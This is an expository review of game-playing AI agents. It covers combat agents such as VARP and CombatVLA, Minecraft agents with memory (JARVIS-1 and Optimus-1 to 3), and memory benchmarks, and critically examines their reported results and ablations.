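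VARP's results in easy fights are little evidence that it learned combat moves. It began with hand-written functions for fighting and healing, and removing the module that writes moves mainly affected fights against harder enemies. Most of the near-perfect results could come from choosing sensibly among moves that people had supplied.

### Whether recombining two moves is exploration

VARP meets part of the definition of skill exploration. It had no function for the Bullguard's triple chop, so it wrote one, tried it in the fight and then changed it. The resulting function has a name, a condition (the Bullguard raises its weapon) and a procedure, and VARP can reuse it.

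VARP has a weaker test of success than Voyager, which requires one apparent success before it stores a skill. VARP's self-reflection step judges whether the last action had the right effect, but Chen and colleagues describe no check that a new function must pass before it enters the library. A function that avoided damage only because the enemy missed could stay in the library with a description that makes it look reliable.

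The range of possible moves is also small. Two commands can form $2^9 = 512$ different sequences of nine presses, and only 126 of these have four dodges and five attacks. The VLM proposes a sequence based on its description of the enemy's attack, without searching the possibilities systematically. The researchers choose which enemy VARP learns to respond to, whereas in Voyager GPT-4 proposes new tasks. VARP therefore explores only in a narrow sense, because it discovers new combinations of actions but no new kinds of action or new goals.

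Even a small space can contain useful discoveries, such as striking between the chops instead of waiting for them to end. A person learning the same fight would try something similar. Better evidence would come from comparing the first and final versions of each move over many fights and checking whether a move learned in one fight helps in the next.

### CombatVLA trains the moves into a small model

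A year later, the same Alibaba group trained *CombatVLA* (Chen, Bu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language-action model (VLA) with 3 billion parameters that goes directly from frames to key presses. It has no library of moves, because whatever it learns about fighting is in its weights.

The training data came from six players who had finished Black Myth: Wukong. They recorded their play with a program that logged every key press and matched it to the next frame. The researchers selected about 25,000 screenshots from fights against two very hard bosses, the Wandering Wight and Guangzhi, and made 5,000 training examples. Each example pairs the keys pressed with an explanation. The explanations are largely standard texts, one for each type of action. For example, the explanation for a dodge is that the enemy is about to attack.

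Training had three stages:

1. The model saw clips of 20 frames at ten frames per second, with the actions listed in order but not matched to particular frames. This taught it roughly what happens in a fight.
2. It saw the four frames leading up to an action and learned to predict that action.
3. The examples put the action first, then a special marker, then the explanation. During play, the software stops the model at the marker and executes the action.

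The third stage keeps the explanations as a training signal without spending time on them in a fight. It cut the average output from about 117 tokens to 43 and the time per decision from 3.73 seconds to 1.85. But the model can no longer use the explanation to choose the action, because the action now comes first.

The training objective combines ordinary text prediction with an extra term for actions:

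$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

If the most important action in the recording appears in the model's answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ pulls the model's internal representations of the images and the action closer together. If the action is missing, the term pushes them apart and adds a penalty. The weight $\alpha$ is largest for healing, which is rare but can decide a fight.

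Chen and colleagues tested CombatVLA's understanding with 914 questions about screenshots. It averaged 63.6 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the model it was trained from and 57.9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the other models. Most of the gain came from questions about whether to heal, dodge or attack, on which CombatVLA scored 69.7 percent and the original model 57.1 percent. CombatVLA scored 60.8 percent on simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the enemy's health was high, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

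Chen and colleagues tested agents in actual fights, with ten attempts at each of ten fights in Black Myth: Wukong and three fights in Sekiro: Shadows Die Twice, another action role-playing game built around precise timing. CombatVLA matched ten human players on some easy fights and had a higher success rate than the players, Cradle and VARP on the rest. Eleven of the thirteen fights were not in CombatVLA's training data. VARP did badly in the hard and very hard fights of Black Myth: Wukong, and its success rate fell sharply in Sekiro.

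CombatVLA was also about 49 times as fast as VARP. Each decision took 1.85 seconds and one model call with CombatVLA, compared with 90.23 seconds and ten calls with VARP. At VARP's speed, the 13.5 decisions in a winning fight with the Bullguard would add about 20 minutes of pauses to about two minutes of fighting.

CombatVLA's higher success rate more likely comes from training on skilled play than from speed, which can't explain it because the researchers paused the game for every method. CombatVLA also receives three frames from roughly the last second before each decision, which can show whether an axe is rising or falling. For the two very hard bosses, the researchers set the character's attack to 100 and defence to 600 for all methods, so those results don't apply to a character with ordinary equipment. The success rates are also imprecise because each fight was run only ten times. Five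 wins in ten, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 81 percent.

There is little independent evidence on VARP or CombatVLA. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) left both out of their comparison in *AutoRPG* because neither was open-source, although the Alibaba group had promised to release them. *3A-VLA* (2026) reproduces CombatVLA's method with a larger model in Game for Peace, a battle-royale shooter. The reproduction succeeded in 42.1 percent of combat tests, slightly less than the 44.3 percent for a model trained by plain imitation on the same recordings. This is weak evidence against the original results, because a rival group ran the reproduction in another genre, but it doesn't support the idea that CombatVLA's special training stages made it work.

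### Combat agents of 2026

Newer agents mostly avoid using large models during fights. In AutoRPG, a language model chooses a team of characters and a sequence of attacks before the fight begins. During the fight, which runs without pauses, small programs track the enemy, carry out the attacks, move, dodge and recover from states such as being frozen. Rules handle simple dodges, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on human examples and then by reinforcement learning handles complex ones.

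AutoRPG won all ten attempts at each of the eight easy, medium and hard fights in Genshin Impact, a role-playing game with teams of characters. It never beat the two very hard bosses, even though its dodging model had practised on them, and removed only 26 percent of one boss's health and 18 percent of the other's. BetterGI, a program that repeats a fixed attack sequence written by people, also won every easy and medium fight when Lin and colleagues gave it the same team. So beating easy enemies may not show that VARP understands their attacks.

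Models that learn from human play also struggle with new games. Without training on Elden Ring, the model in *3A-VLA* landed at least one hit in only 21.4 percent of trials in that game. The model in *Lumine* (2025), trained on Genshin Impact, could walk and fight at a basic level in Black Myth: Wukong but could not complete longer tasks.

Reinforcement-learning agents have become more flexible than the earlier ones that Chen and colleagues criticised when they introduced VARP. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a combat agent trained for Horizon Forbidden West, a game in which a hunter fights large machines. The agent was rewarded for winning and for following a requested style, such as fighting with traps. It trained in different styles against 19 kinds of enemy. In 57,000 test battles, it generally followed the requested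 style. Its win rates included 83 percent for close combat and 92 percent for traps.

The agent won 88 to 95 percent of fights against three enemies absent from training, so a reinforcement-learning agent does not need retraining for every new opponent if its training is varied enough. It won 75 percent of fights against one Thunderjaw, among the toughest machines, but only 23 percent against two. Its character had full health and upgraded weapons. The number of battles makes these win rates much more precise than VARP's, but Capobianco and colleagues had the cooperation of the game's developers, and few researchers could train an agent this way in a commercial game.

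*System-One RSI* (Fu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns to VARP's problem of learning a boss's timing from a few fights. It points out that a written description may not be precise enough, because two successive frames can both show an enemy with a raised weapon, yet a dodge succeeds only from the second. VARP's condition "Bullguard raises weapon" would fit both frames, which may be one reason its first answer needed so many dodges.

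Their agent uses a 27-billion-parameter model that doesn't write out its reasoning during a fight. For each question about the current images, such as whether an attack is imminent, the model scores a short fixed list of answers and takes the most probable one. A rule-based controller combines these answers with its record of recent events to choose which keys to press. After a batch of fights, slower reasoning models examine the recordings, label the frames and train the fast model on its mistakes, giving more weight to rare situations. They can also rewrite the controller's rules, all without a human demonstration of the fight.

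In Black Myth: Wukong, this training raised an evading character's average survival time from 160.9 to 260.5 seconds under the same controller settings. A separate version that also attacked and healed won 10 of 15 fights, with an exact confidence interval of 38 to 88 percent. Fu and colleagues report this as a rise from 0 percent, but the winning version had different rules as well as a trained model, so the rise cannot be attributed to better timing alone. The agent's practice is closer to full skill exploration than VARP's recombination is, because the outcomes of its own fights change both when it acts and which actions its rules allow.

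## How Optimus-1 remembers recipes and past attempts

A boss fight lasts a few minutes, and VARP mostly needs to remember a short list of moves from it. A diamond task in Minecraft can take half an hour, and an agent can fail it by not knowing a recipe, repeating an earlier mistake, or losing track of what it was doing. Preventing each of these failures requires a different kind of memory.

Knowledge memory supplies the missing recipe, and experience memory supplies the record of the earlier mistake. Working memory holds the current plan and the last few actions, and the harness can discard it after the attempt. Li and colleagues take the distinction between knowledge and experience from cognitive science, which separates semantic memory of general facts, such as that bees make honey, from episodic memory of particular events, such as being stung at a picnic.

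An agent's memory needs a store that outlasts a single model call, a rule for what to write into it and a rule for what to fetch. The model can use a stored fact only after the harness puts it into the prompt, which lasts for one call. Sending the whole record with every call isn't practical, because half an hour of Minecraft at 20 frames per second produces 36,000 images.

Trained weights are also a form of memory. The weights of STEVE-1, the network that moves Optimus-1's character, contain whatever it learned about walking up to a tree and chopping it. Unlike weights, an external store lets a researcher look up a recipe or correct one by changing a single entry. Researchers can also give the store to a different model, as Li and colleagues did with two open ones. Weights are faster to use because they need no retrieval step, which matters for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

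### JARVIS-1 and its store of successful plans

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023, a different group from Voyager's) had already given a Minecraft agent an experience memory. Each entry consists of a task, the situation in which the agent attempted it (including a screenshot and the inventory), and the list of sub-goals that worked.

When JARVIS-1 receives a task, its language model first works backwards. An enchanting table needs a book, diamonds and obsidian, so the harness searches for entries on obtaining each of those. It keeps the entries whose task descriptions are similar enough, ranks them by how closely their screenshots match the current view, and puts the best plans into the prompt. Wang and colleagues write this as

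$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $z$ a stored entry and $y$ the new plan. The first factor measures how relevant the entry is, and the second is the probability that the model generates plan $y$ given that entry.

The model then checks its plan for errors, such as never making a crafting table, by predicting the inventory after every step. If a step fails in the game, the model explains the failure and plans again. This helped on long tasks, where pickaxes wear out. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to 60 minutes, JARVIS-1's success rate for a diamond pickaxe rose from 6.2 to 12.5 percent. The version of Video PreTraining they tested for comparison gained only half a percentage point, partly because it behaved erratically once its pickaxe broke.

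JARVIS-1 filled its memory by attempting tasks it chose itself. Several copies played in parallel and shared one memory. After four rounds, this memory contained 425 successful attempts, and success rates for the main items had risen as it grew. JARVIS-1's success rate on diamond tasks averaged 8.99 percent, compared with 2.42 percent for DEPS, an earlier agent from the same group without such a memory. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to memory.

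Li and colleagues object that JARVIS-1 stores its images without summarising them, which takes up space and slows retrieval. This wasn't an urgent problem with only 425 entries. The more important limitation is probably that JARVIS-1 doesn't store failed attempts, so it can't compare its current difficulties with past failures.

### The recipe graph

Optimus-1, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, has separate stores for knowledge and experience. The knowledge is a directed graph, which Li and colleagues call the Hierarchical Directed Knowledge Graph. Each node is an object, and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that the player needs $u$ to make or obtain $v$. Given a target $x$, the harness retrieves the part of the graph that leads to it. In effect, this is the set

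$$\mathcal{V}_x = \{x\} \cup \{u \in \mathcal{V} : \text{a path of arrows leads from } u \text{ to } x\}$$

together with the arrows between its members. The harness then performs a topological sort, which lists the objects so that each one comes after everything it depends on. This is possible only if the arrows contain no loop.

Take the stone sword. It needs one stick and two cobblestones, and mining cobblestone needs a wooden pickaxe. The pickaxe needs three planks and two sticks, and both tools need a crafting table, which costs four planks. Two planks make four sticks, and one log makes four planks. The total is nine planks, so the agent needs three logs. A valid order is:

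1. Chop three logs.
2. Craft twelve planks.
3. Craft a crafting table.
4. Craft four sticks.
5. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
6. Mine two cobblestones.
7. Craft the stone sword.

The sort puts the steps in order, and the quantities come from the recipes. Steps 3 and 4 could be swapped, but both must come before the pickaxe. A language model that plans from general knowledge can get any of these details wrong, and one missing item stops all the later steps.

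Li and colleagues report that a graph with 851 objects takes up less than a megabyte, and that adding a recipe affects only the nodes and arrows involved.

### The experience pool

The second store, the Abstracted Multimodal Experience Pool, keeps summaries of past attempts. The harness first reduces the video to one frame per second, so a five-minute attempt shrinks from 6,000 frames to 300. These frames then pass through a buffer that holds 16. When a new frame arrives and the buffer is full, the harness compares neighbouring images and removes the most redundant one, so a long walk across the same field doesn't push out frames of other events.

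MineCLIP, a model trained to match Minecraft video with text, then scores how well the buffered frames fit the current sub-goal. If the score passes a threshold, the harness saves the frames with the text of the sub-goal. It also stores the surroundings, the agent's initial state and the full plan. Unlike JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 also keeps failures. If the agent decides partway through a sub-goal that it has to replan, the harness adds the frames to the pool as a failed case.

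### From a plan to key presses

During an attempt, GPT-4V first describes the screenshot: the health and food bars, the items at hand and the type of terrain. It then receives this description and the sorted list of materials, and writes the whole plan at once:

$$g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n = p_\theta(o, t, p_\eta(t))$$

The plan is the sequence of sub-goals $g_1$ to $g_n$, $o$ is the screenshot, $t$ is the task and $p_\eta(t)$ is the retrieved part of the graph. The screenshot matters because the recipes are the same everywhere but the starting point varies. In one example, the agent had to mine a diamond and started in a cave. The first step in the graph is chopping a tree, so the planner added a step for leaving the cave.

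STEVE-1 receives one sub-goal at a time and produces mouse and keyboard actions, except for crafting and smelting, which take a single command each.

At regular intervals, GPT-4V also acts as the "reflector". It compares a screenshot from before the sub-goal with the current screenshot and gives one of three verdicts. COMPLETE moves the agent on to the next sub-goal, CONTINUE lets STEVE-1 carry on, and REPLAN sends the agent back to the planner. To inform the verdict, the harness retrieves a past case of each verdict from the experience pool and shows GPT-4V its before and after images.

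The reflector's prompt instructs the model to look for poor health, hunger or danger. If the model chooses REPLAN, it must also say which of two situations the agent is in (fallen into a hole or trapped, or in the water). People wrote these two categories in advance, so part of the agent's apparent learning from failure comes from a short list of common Minecraft accidents.

Optimus-1's planner reads the recipe graph, and its reflector reads the experience pool. Past attempts can help Optimus-1 notice that it is in trouble, but Li and colleagues describe no step in which the planner consults them before writing a new plan. Later designs such as *MineEvolve* (2026) also use feedback from earlier attempts when planning. The controller, STEVE-1, reads neither store. *WISE* (2026) addresses this gap by giving the controller a memory of events.

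### How much the agent learned by itself

Optimus-1 fills both stores before the tests through "free exploration-teacher guidance". In free exploration, the researchers give several copies of the agent random tasks, places and materials. For example, a copy might receive three planks, two sticks and the task of crafting a wooden pickaxe. If it succeeds, the harness adds the recipe to a graph that all the copies share. If the materials are wrong, the attempt can still enter the experience pool as a failure. Only the controller is active at this stage, so the agent doesn't reason about which materials to try.

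In teacher guidance, the agent receives complete plans for longer tasks. Li and colleagues picked five tasks from each of seven groups. A script turned the recipes from the Minecraft Wiki into a graph and sorted it. GPT-4 then wrote out the plan, and the agent carried it out and stored the result.

Li and colleagues call this "self-evolution". They tested it over four rounds, each with 150 exploration tasks and 10 guided ones, and success on the test tasks rose from round to round. Because every round included both kinds of task, we can't tell how much the agent would have learned without guidance. They also say that the guided tasks are not in the benchmark, but the diamond sword, their own example of a guided task, is in it.

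The size of the graph is another reason to doubt that the agent learned it mainly through trial and error. A graph of 851 objects would cover most of the 975 items in this version of the game. If the tested agent used one that large, 160 learning tasks are unlikely to have supplied most of it, and the wiki probably contributed a great deal. This matters little for playing the game, since people look up recipes too, but the results test whether an agent can use correct recipes and are little evidence of whether it can discover them. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) studies that harder problem, with an agent that must infer the graph from its own successes and failures and correct its stored version.

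### Results on 67 tasks

Li and colleagues tested Optimus-1 on 67 tasks in seven groups, always starting with an empty inventory. They report running each task at least 30 times, but their detailed results list only 26 or 27 runs for three tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Task group | GPT-4V without memory | JARVIS-1 | Optimus-1 | Human volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
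| Wood | 41.42 | 93.76 | 98.60 | 100.00 |
| Stone | 20.89 | 89.20 | 92.35 | 100.00 |
| Iron | 0.00 | 36.15 | 46.69 | 86.00 |
| Gold | 0.00 | 7.20 | 8.51 | 17.31 |
| Diamond | 0.00 | 8.98 | 11.61 | 16.98 |
| Redstone | 0.00 | 16.31 | 25.02 | 33.27 |
| Armour | 0.00 | 15.82 | 19.47 | 28.48 |
| Average of the last five groups | 0.00 | 16.89 | 22.26 | 36.41 |

Optimus-1 had the highest success rate of any agent in every group. Li and colleagues report a 29.28 percent relative improvement over JARVIS-1 on diamond tasks, where Optimus-1 succeeded in 11.61 percent of runs and JARVIS-1 in 8.98 percent. Based on the number of runs in the two papers, the standard error of this 2.63-point difference is about 1.9 points, so chance alone could produce it. The evidence is much stronger for iron tasks, where the difference is 10.54 points, about five times its standard error. Optimus-1 still did worse than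 JARVIS-1 on three of the sixteen iron tasks.

The two agents also seem to have played under different conditions. For the tasks that both papers cover, the success rates in *JARVIS-1* average 36.15 percent for iron and 7.20 percent for gold. These are exactly the figures in the table, so Li and colleagues probably copied the results instead of running JARVIS-1 again. JARVIS-1 had the advantages of playing in peaceful mode and permanent daylight, keeping its items when it died, and starting nearly all of these tasks with an iron axe. But Li and colleagues had raised the chance of diamonds appearing to 20 percent, and Wang and colleagues list no such change. The higher chance of diamonds could account for the whole difference on diamond tasks.

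Success rates on single tasks in the diamond group are also noisy. Optimus-1 crafted a diamond pickaxe in 15.71 percent of runs but mined a diamond in only 9.09 percent, even though crafting the pickaxe requires three diamonds.

The claim of near-human performance holds for wood and stone tasks. It means less for gold and diamond tasks, where the human volunteers also failed more than 80% of the time, so Optimus-1 could not trail them by much. Iron tasks are a better test because people usually finish them, and Optimus-1 was about 39 points behind on those.

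### What each kind of memory adds

Li and colleagues removed parts of Optimus-1 and tested what was left on 18 of the tasks:

| Version | Stone | Iron | Gold | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 25.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Planner and reflector, no memory | 47.37 | 18.11 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| With experience | 64.20 | 24.19 | 3.08 | 1.86 |
| With knowledge | 69.63 | 38.33 | 3.49 | 2.42 |
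| With both | 94.26 | 53.33 | 11.54 | 9.59 |

On iron tasks, experience alone added 6.08 percentage points and knowledge alone added 20.22. Together they added 35.22, which is 8.92 more than the sum. It is tempting to conclude that each memory makes the other more useful, but there is a simpler explanation. A run succeeds only if the plan is right and the agent also gets out of trouble along the way. If the two memories help with these separately, their effects should multiply. Experience multiplied the success rate by about 1.34 and knowledge by about 2.12, which gives

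$$18.11 \times \frac{24.19}{18.11} \times \frac{38.33}{18.11} \approx 51.2$$

The measured rate was 53.33. For stone, the same calculation gives 94.4, and the measured rate was 94.26. The larger joint gain is therefore about what one would expect from two memories that fix different problems. The gold and diamond results are well above the product, but the lower rates there probably come from only a few successes each.

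The starting point of 18.11 percent is uncertain. Li and colleagues say that the GPT-4V baseline in their main results could also plan and reflect but had no memory, which sounds like the same agent. But that baseline scored zero on all sixteen iron tasks, including the five in this test. The two set-ups must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain. If the true starting point is lower, memory contributed more.

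A second test varied which past cases the reflector was given. On iron tasks, the success rate was 36.32 percent without any cases, 46.98 percent with successes only, 45.47 percent with failures only and 53.33 percent with both. Failures were about as useful as successes, which supports keeping them. The 6.35-point gain on iron from adding failures to successes is less certain, because its standard error is nearly 6 points if each of the five iron tasks had 30 runs. The gain is probably real, since it appears in all five groups, but the reflector also had more examples when it was given both.

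The "no cases" version in this second test should be the same as the knowledge-only version in the first, but the two scored 79.26 and 69.63 percent on stone tasks. Because two apparently identical agents differed by almost ten points, the smaller differences are weak evidence that one version is better than another.

### Optimus-2 and the controller

Wang et al. and Li et al. both attributed many of their agents' failures to the controller, STEVE-1. In diamond tasks, JARVIS-1 often gave a workable instruction that STEVE-1 failed to carry out. Li et al. blamed STEVE-1 for Optimus-1's weakness at building a house or beating the Ender Dragon.

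*Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the planner and memory of Optimus-1 but replaces STEVE-1 with a new controller called GOAP (goal-observation-action conditioned policy). GOAP combines each frame with the action that led to it, because what a player sees depends partly on what they have just done. It then compresses the whole sequence so far into a fixed number of vectors, which are a form of working memory inside the controller. A small vision-language model with 1.3 billion parameters reads the sub-goal, the current frame and these vectors, and a component from Video PreTraining converts its output into key presses and mouse movements.

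Li and colleagues generated most of the new training data by having STEVE-1 attempt eight basic tasks many times and keeping 25,000 videos of successful runs that hadn't taken too long. They also used recordings of human players. The resulting controller collected an average of 25.7 blocks of stone per run, compared with 3.2 for STEVE-1, and 15 logs, compared with 11. Its average yield over four basic tasks fell from 19.0 items to 12.2 without the components that summarise the past.

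GOAP also handles loosely worded instructions better. STEVE-1 could not act on "I need some iron ores, what should I do?", while GOAP found the ore.

Since *Optimus-2* reports results for both controllers with and without the memory-based planner, it is possible to compare the two changes. These are the success rates on iron tasks, in percent:

| Planner | STEVE-1 | GOAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V without memory | 0 | 12 |
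| GPT-4V with Optimus-1's memory | 46 | 53 |

Changing the controller added 12 points without memory and 7 with it. Changing the planner added 46 points with STEVE-1 and 41 with GOAP. Some of the planner's gain probably comes from reflection, because the plain GPT-4V version again scored zero with STEVE-1. But even when measured from the ablation's 18.11 percent, memory added more than the new controller. On diamond tasks, Optimus-2 reached about 13 percent, compared with about 11 percent for Optimus-1.

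An eightfold improvement at mining stone improved performance on long tasks surprisingly little. One reason may be that a stone pickaxe needs only three cobblestones, so collecting 25 does not help the agent with the next step. Finding iron in an unfamiliar cave is a different skill from digging quickly through whatever is nearby. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which pairs a newer controller with its own harness, likewise reports that executing single steps better did not bring comparable gains on long tasks.

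Most of Optimus-1's remaining failures may come from its controller, STEVE-1. Optimus-1 crafts an iron pickaxe in 59 percent of runs, a task in which Li and colleagues count 13 sub-goals. Many of these are crafting or smelting commands, which are unlikely to fail if the materials are there. So if the plan is right, most of the failures must happen in the few steps where STEVE-1 has to find and collect something.

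### Optimus-3 and recipes in the weights

*Optimus-3* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate planner and controller with a single model, built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, that plans, acts, checks its progress and answers questions about what it sees. The model has one shared component, a specialised component for each type of task, and a small classifier that selects which to use. When the model acts, it skips some layers so that each action takes less than 50 milliseconds, fast enough for Minecraft's 20 actions per second.

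The recipe graph of Optimus-1 became a source of training data. Li and colleagues used it to generate correct plans, had STEVE-1 carry them out, and trained the new model on the plans and the successful recordings. The graph also served as a judge during reinforcement learning. For a planning task, the reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\left(y_m^{\text{think}} \in \mathcal{G}\right) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(y_n^{\text{ans}} = y_n^{\text{gold}}\right)$$

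where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of the model's $M$ reasoning steps that agree with the recipe graph $\mathcal{G}$, and the second is the share of its $N$ plan steps that match the correct plan. The model thus earns less for a correct plan that it reached through an invented recipe.

This moved the recipes from an external store into the model's weights. On 103 test plans, Optimus-3 scored 94 percent, compared with 5 percent for the original Qwen model and 20 percent for GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues generated the training data without the graph and their other sources of game knowledge, planning accuracy fell by 81 percent.

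Success in the game improved much less. Optimus-3 completed 55 percent of iron tasks and 15 percent of diamond tasks, both two points more than Optimus-2. It scored 94 percent on the test plans, so missing recipes can explain few of the remaining failures.

The largest reported gain is on tasks that Li and colleagues call open-ended, in which the agent starts with random materials and has to adapt its plan to them. Optimus-3 succeeded in 60 percent of these runs and Optimus-1 in 16 percent, with 20 runs for each of five tasks. Agents that follow a fixed recipe list adapt poorly to their inventory. In one example, JARVIS-1 misread its inventory and planned to make a wooden and a stone pickaxe it didn't need.

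But the size of the gap is hard to believe. Optimus-1 made a wooden pickaxe in only 20 percent of these runs, although in its own benchmark it made one in all 30 runs, starting from an empty inventory. GPT-5-Thinking, used as a planner for STEVE-1, made one in 10 percent. Starting with some materials should make the task easier, so the test format probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues measured progress in five stages, including describing the scene, locating objects and answering a question about the result, and they had trained Optimus-3 on all of these.

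Recipes stored in weights are also harder to correct, a drawback that none of these tests measure. If a game update changes a recipe, someone can correct Optimus-1's graph by editing a few arrows, whereas Optimus-3 would need new training data and another round of training.

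## What tests show that memory adds

Optimus-1's two memories together roughly tripled its success on iron tasks, but that result doesn't explain how memory helped. The claim that agents play better when they remember more depends on four premises. The agent must have recorded the useful event, the harness must retrieve it at the right moment, the model must act on it, and it must still be true. If each probability below is conditional on the earlier ones, a memory helps with probability

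$$P(\text{help}) = p_{\text{recorded}} \times p_{\text{retrieved}} \times p_{\text{used}} \times p_{\text{still true}}$$

If each of four steps works 80 percent of the time, all four work only 41 percent of the time. A failure at the last step can also leave an agent worse off than if it had no memory, because it may rely on an outdated note and do something it would not otherwise have tried.

### Recording the useful event

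*Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory (MFM) built from ordinary files. The harness saves screenshots, game states, actions and outcomes as episodes, and lists each episode in a searchable index with its time, place and a short description. It also keeps a map of places the agent has visited. The model writes the remaining files, which contain notes on facts, reusable procedures and its current plan. Its notes cite the episodes that support them, and the episodes never change.

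To test what such a memory has to contain, Su and colleagues let one agent explore a Minecraft world, then started new agents in the same world with none of its memory, its memory up to step 3,000 or step 6,000, or all of it. Each new agent had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold. Agents with no memory succeeded in 1 of 12 runs, and agents with the full memory succeeded in 11 of 12. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear about once in 9,000 experiments.

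Agents whose memory ended before the explorer had found the ore did no better than agents with no memory. So the benefit came from knowing where the ore was, not from the amount of memory or from general experience of the game. The benefit would disappear in a new world, where the ore is somewhere else.

Recording a failure usefully is harder because the agent has to note what went wrong. *MineEvolve* describes a Minecraft agent that records each attempt at a sub-goal in fixed fields. These cover whether the attempt succeeded, how the agent's situation and inventory changed, the type of failure, how much progress the agent made and whether it got stuck. The harness fills them in from the game's data. A language model then turns successes into skills and repeated failures into "remedies", each with a trigger and a repair. In one example, the agent kept walking up to a bank of earth without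 collecting any wood, and the remedy was to break the block in its way first. The agent keeps the completed part of its plan and rewrites only the rest.

An ablation compared three ways of recording failures, with the same planner, controller and limits on memory. On the 42 hardest tasks (iron, redstone, diamond and armour), the agent succeeded 27.1 percent of the time when it recorded only success or failure, 30.0 percent when a model wrote a free-form reflection on the attempt, and 37.1 percent when it recorded the full set of fields. A free-form reflection may mention the obstacle but can leave out when the advice applies or how to deal with the obstacle.

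### Finding it again

With MFM, the agent first searches the index for a place, time or action, then opens the original screenshots of the episodes it finds. Su and colleagues compared this with two simpler memories: PRO-LONG, which searches a text log, and VISTA, which keeps screenshots but has no searchable index. The table shows the average number of milestones each agent reached in three worlds. The diamond task has 10 milestones and the Ender Dragon task has 24.

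| Task | Model | No lasting memory | PRO-LONG | VISTA | MFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Diamond | Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Diamond | GPT-6-Astra | 6.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Dragon | GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Dragon | Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Dragon | GPT-6-Astra | 6.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 16.0 |

A searchable text log provided most of the gain on the diamond task and about half on the longer dragon task. On the dragon task, MFM's lead over the other memories was largest with the strongest model.

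The tests that removed one part of the memory at a time are harder to interpret. GPT-6-Astra reached 16 dragon milestones with the full memory, 9.7 without stored screenshots, 9.3 with a plain chronological log instead of the index, and 9.0 when it no longer reworked its experience into notes and procedures. Each removal lost more than six milestones, and together the losses exceed the 9.7 that the whole memory had added, so the parts must depend on one another. All three reduced versions also did worse than PRO-LONG, a much simpler memory. This may be because the agent's instructions were written for a complete set of files. If so, the tests overstate what each part contributes.

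Milestones measure retrieval only indirectly. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval by asking an agent about a game it has just played. A program generates about 80 questions from the game's log, such as which direction the nearest lake was in at step 103. The researchers compared models given the record of the game in the prompt with models that used a separate memory module.

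In text games, the memory module A-MEM raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 44.9 to 51.9 percent. GPT-5.1 scored about the same with A-MEM (49.9 percent) as without it (49.7 percent). Another module, Mem0, lowered GPT-5.1's score to 36.3 percent. On questions about a single fact, the score fell from 76.7 to 43.4 percent, probably because Mem0 had dropped details that the model could otherwise have read in the log.

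Agents scored 92.1 percent with Mem0 and 46.9 percent without it on questions about events that never happened. An agent that finds nothing in its memory is likely to get such questions right, so the overall score can overstate how well a forgetful agent remembers. In the main test, each agent answered questions about its own game, so no two agents had exactly the same questions.

Screenshots help an agent retrieve past plans only if it can tell similar scenes apart. In *M2PA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues tested a Minecraft agent that looks up past plans partly by comparing images. On hard tasks, it succeeded 52.0 percent of the time with an image encoder trained on Minecraft and 36.7 percent with a general-purpose one. The same encoder also processes the current scene, so some of the gain may come from better perception rather than better retrieval.

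### Acting on what the agent retrieved

Because an agent can retrieve the right episode and then ignore it, Su and colleagues examined what the MFM agents did after opening an old screenshot. On the diamond task, the agents chose a new destination in 17 percent of turns in which they opened an old screenshot and in 7 percent of turns in which they opened no image. In 42 of 48 cases, the new destination was within 8 blocks of where the retrieved episode had happened. A random stored episode would have been that close 37 percent of the time.

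Su and colleagues conclude that retrieval determines where the agent goes next. The match between the retrieved screenshot's location and the agent's next destination supports this, but the agent decides when to retrieve a screenshot. An agent that already intended to return to a cave might open the cave's screenshot to check the way, which would produce the same match. Showing the agent a different screenshot at random would distinguish between the two explanations.

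Their test of stored procedures comes closer to such an experiment. They gave agents three new tasks, with and without scripts an earlier agent had written, and ran each five times. All the agents finished, but those with the scripts needed 1,705 steps instead of 2,422 to make an iron shield, 476 instead of 640 to cook meat, and 1,867 instead of 2,010 to climb out of a hole.

*MineEvolve* tests the agent's use of memory by freezing the memory at different sizes, so that nothing new enters it during the test. It then measures success on hard tasks the agent had not practised.

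| Practice episodes before the test | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and remedies stored | 0 | 75 | 134 | 222 | 334 |
| Success with skills and remedies | 25.1% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| Success with written reflections | 25.1% | 27.3% | 28.4% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

Nearly half the gain came from the first 50 episodes. Extra thinking is unlikely to explain the gain, because model calls per episode rose only from 7.8 to 8.3.

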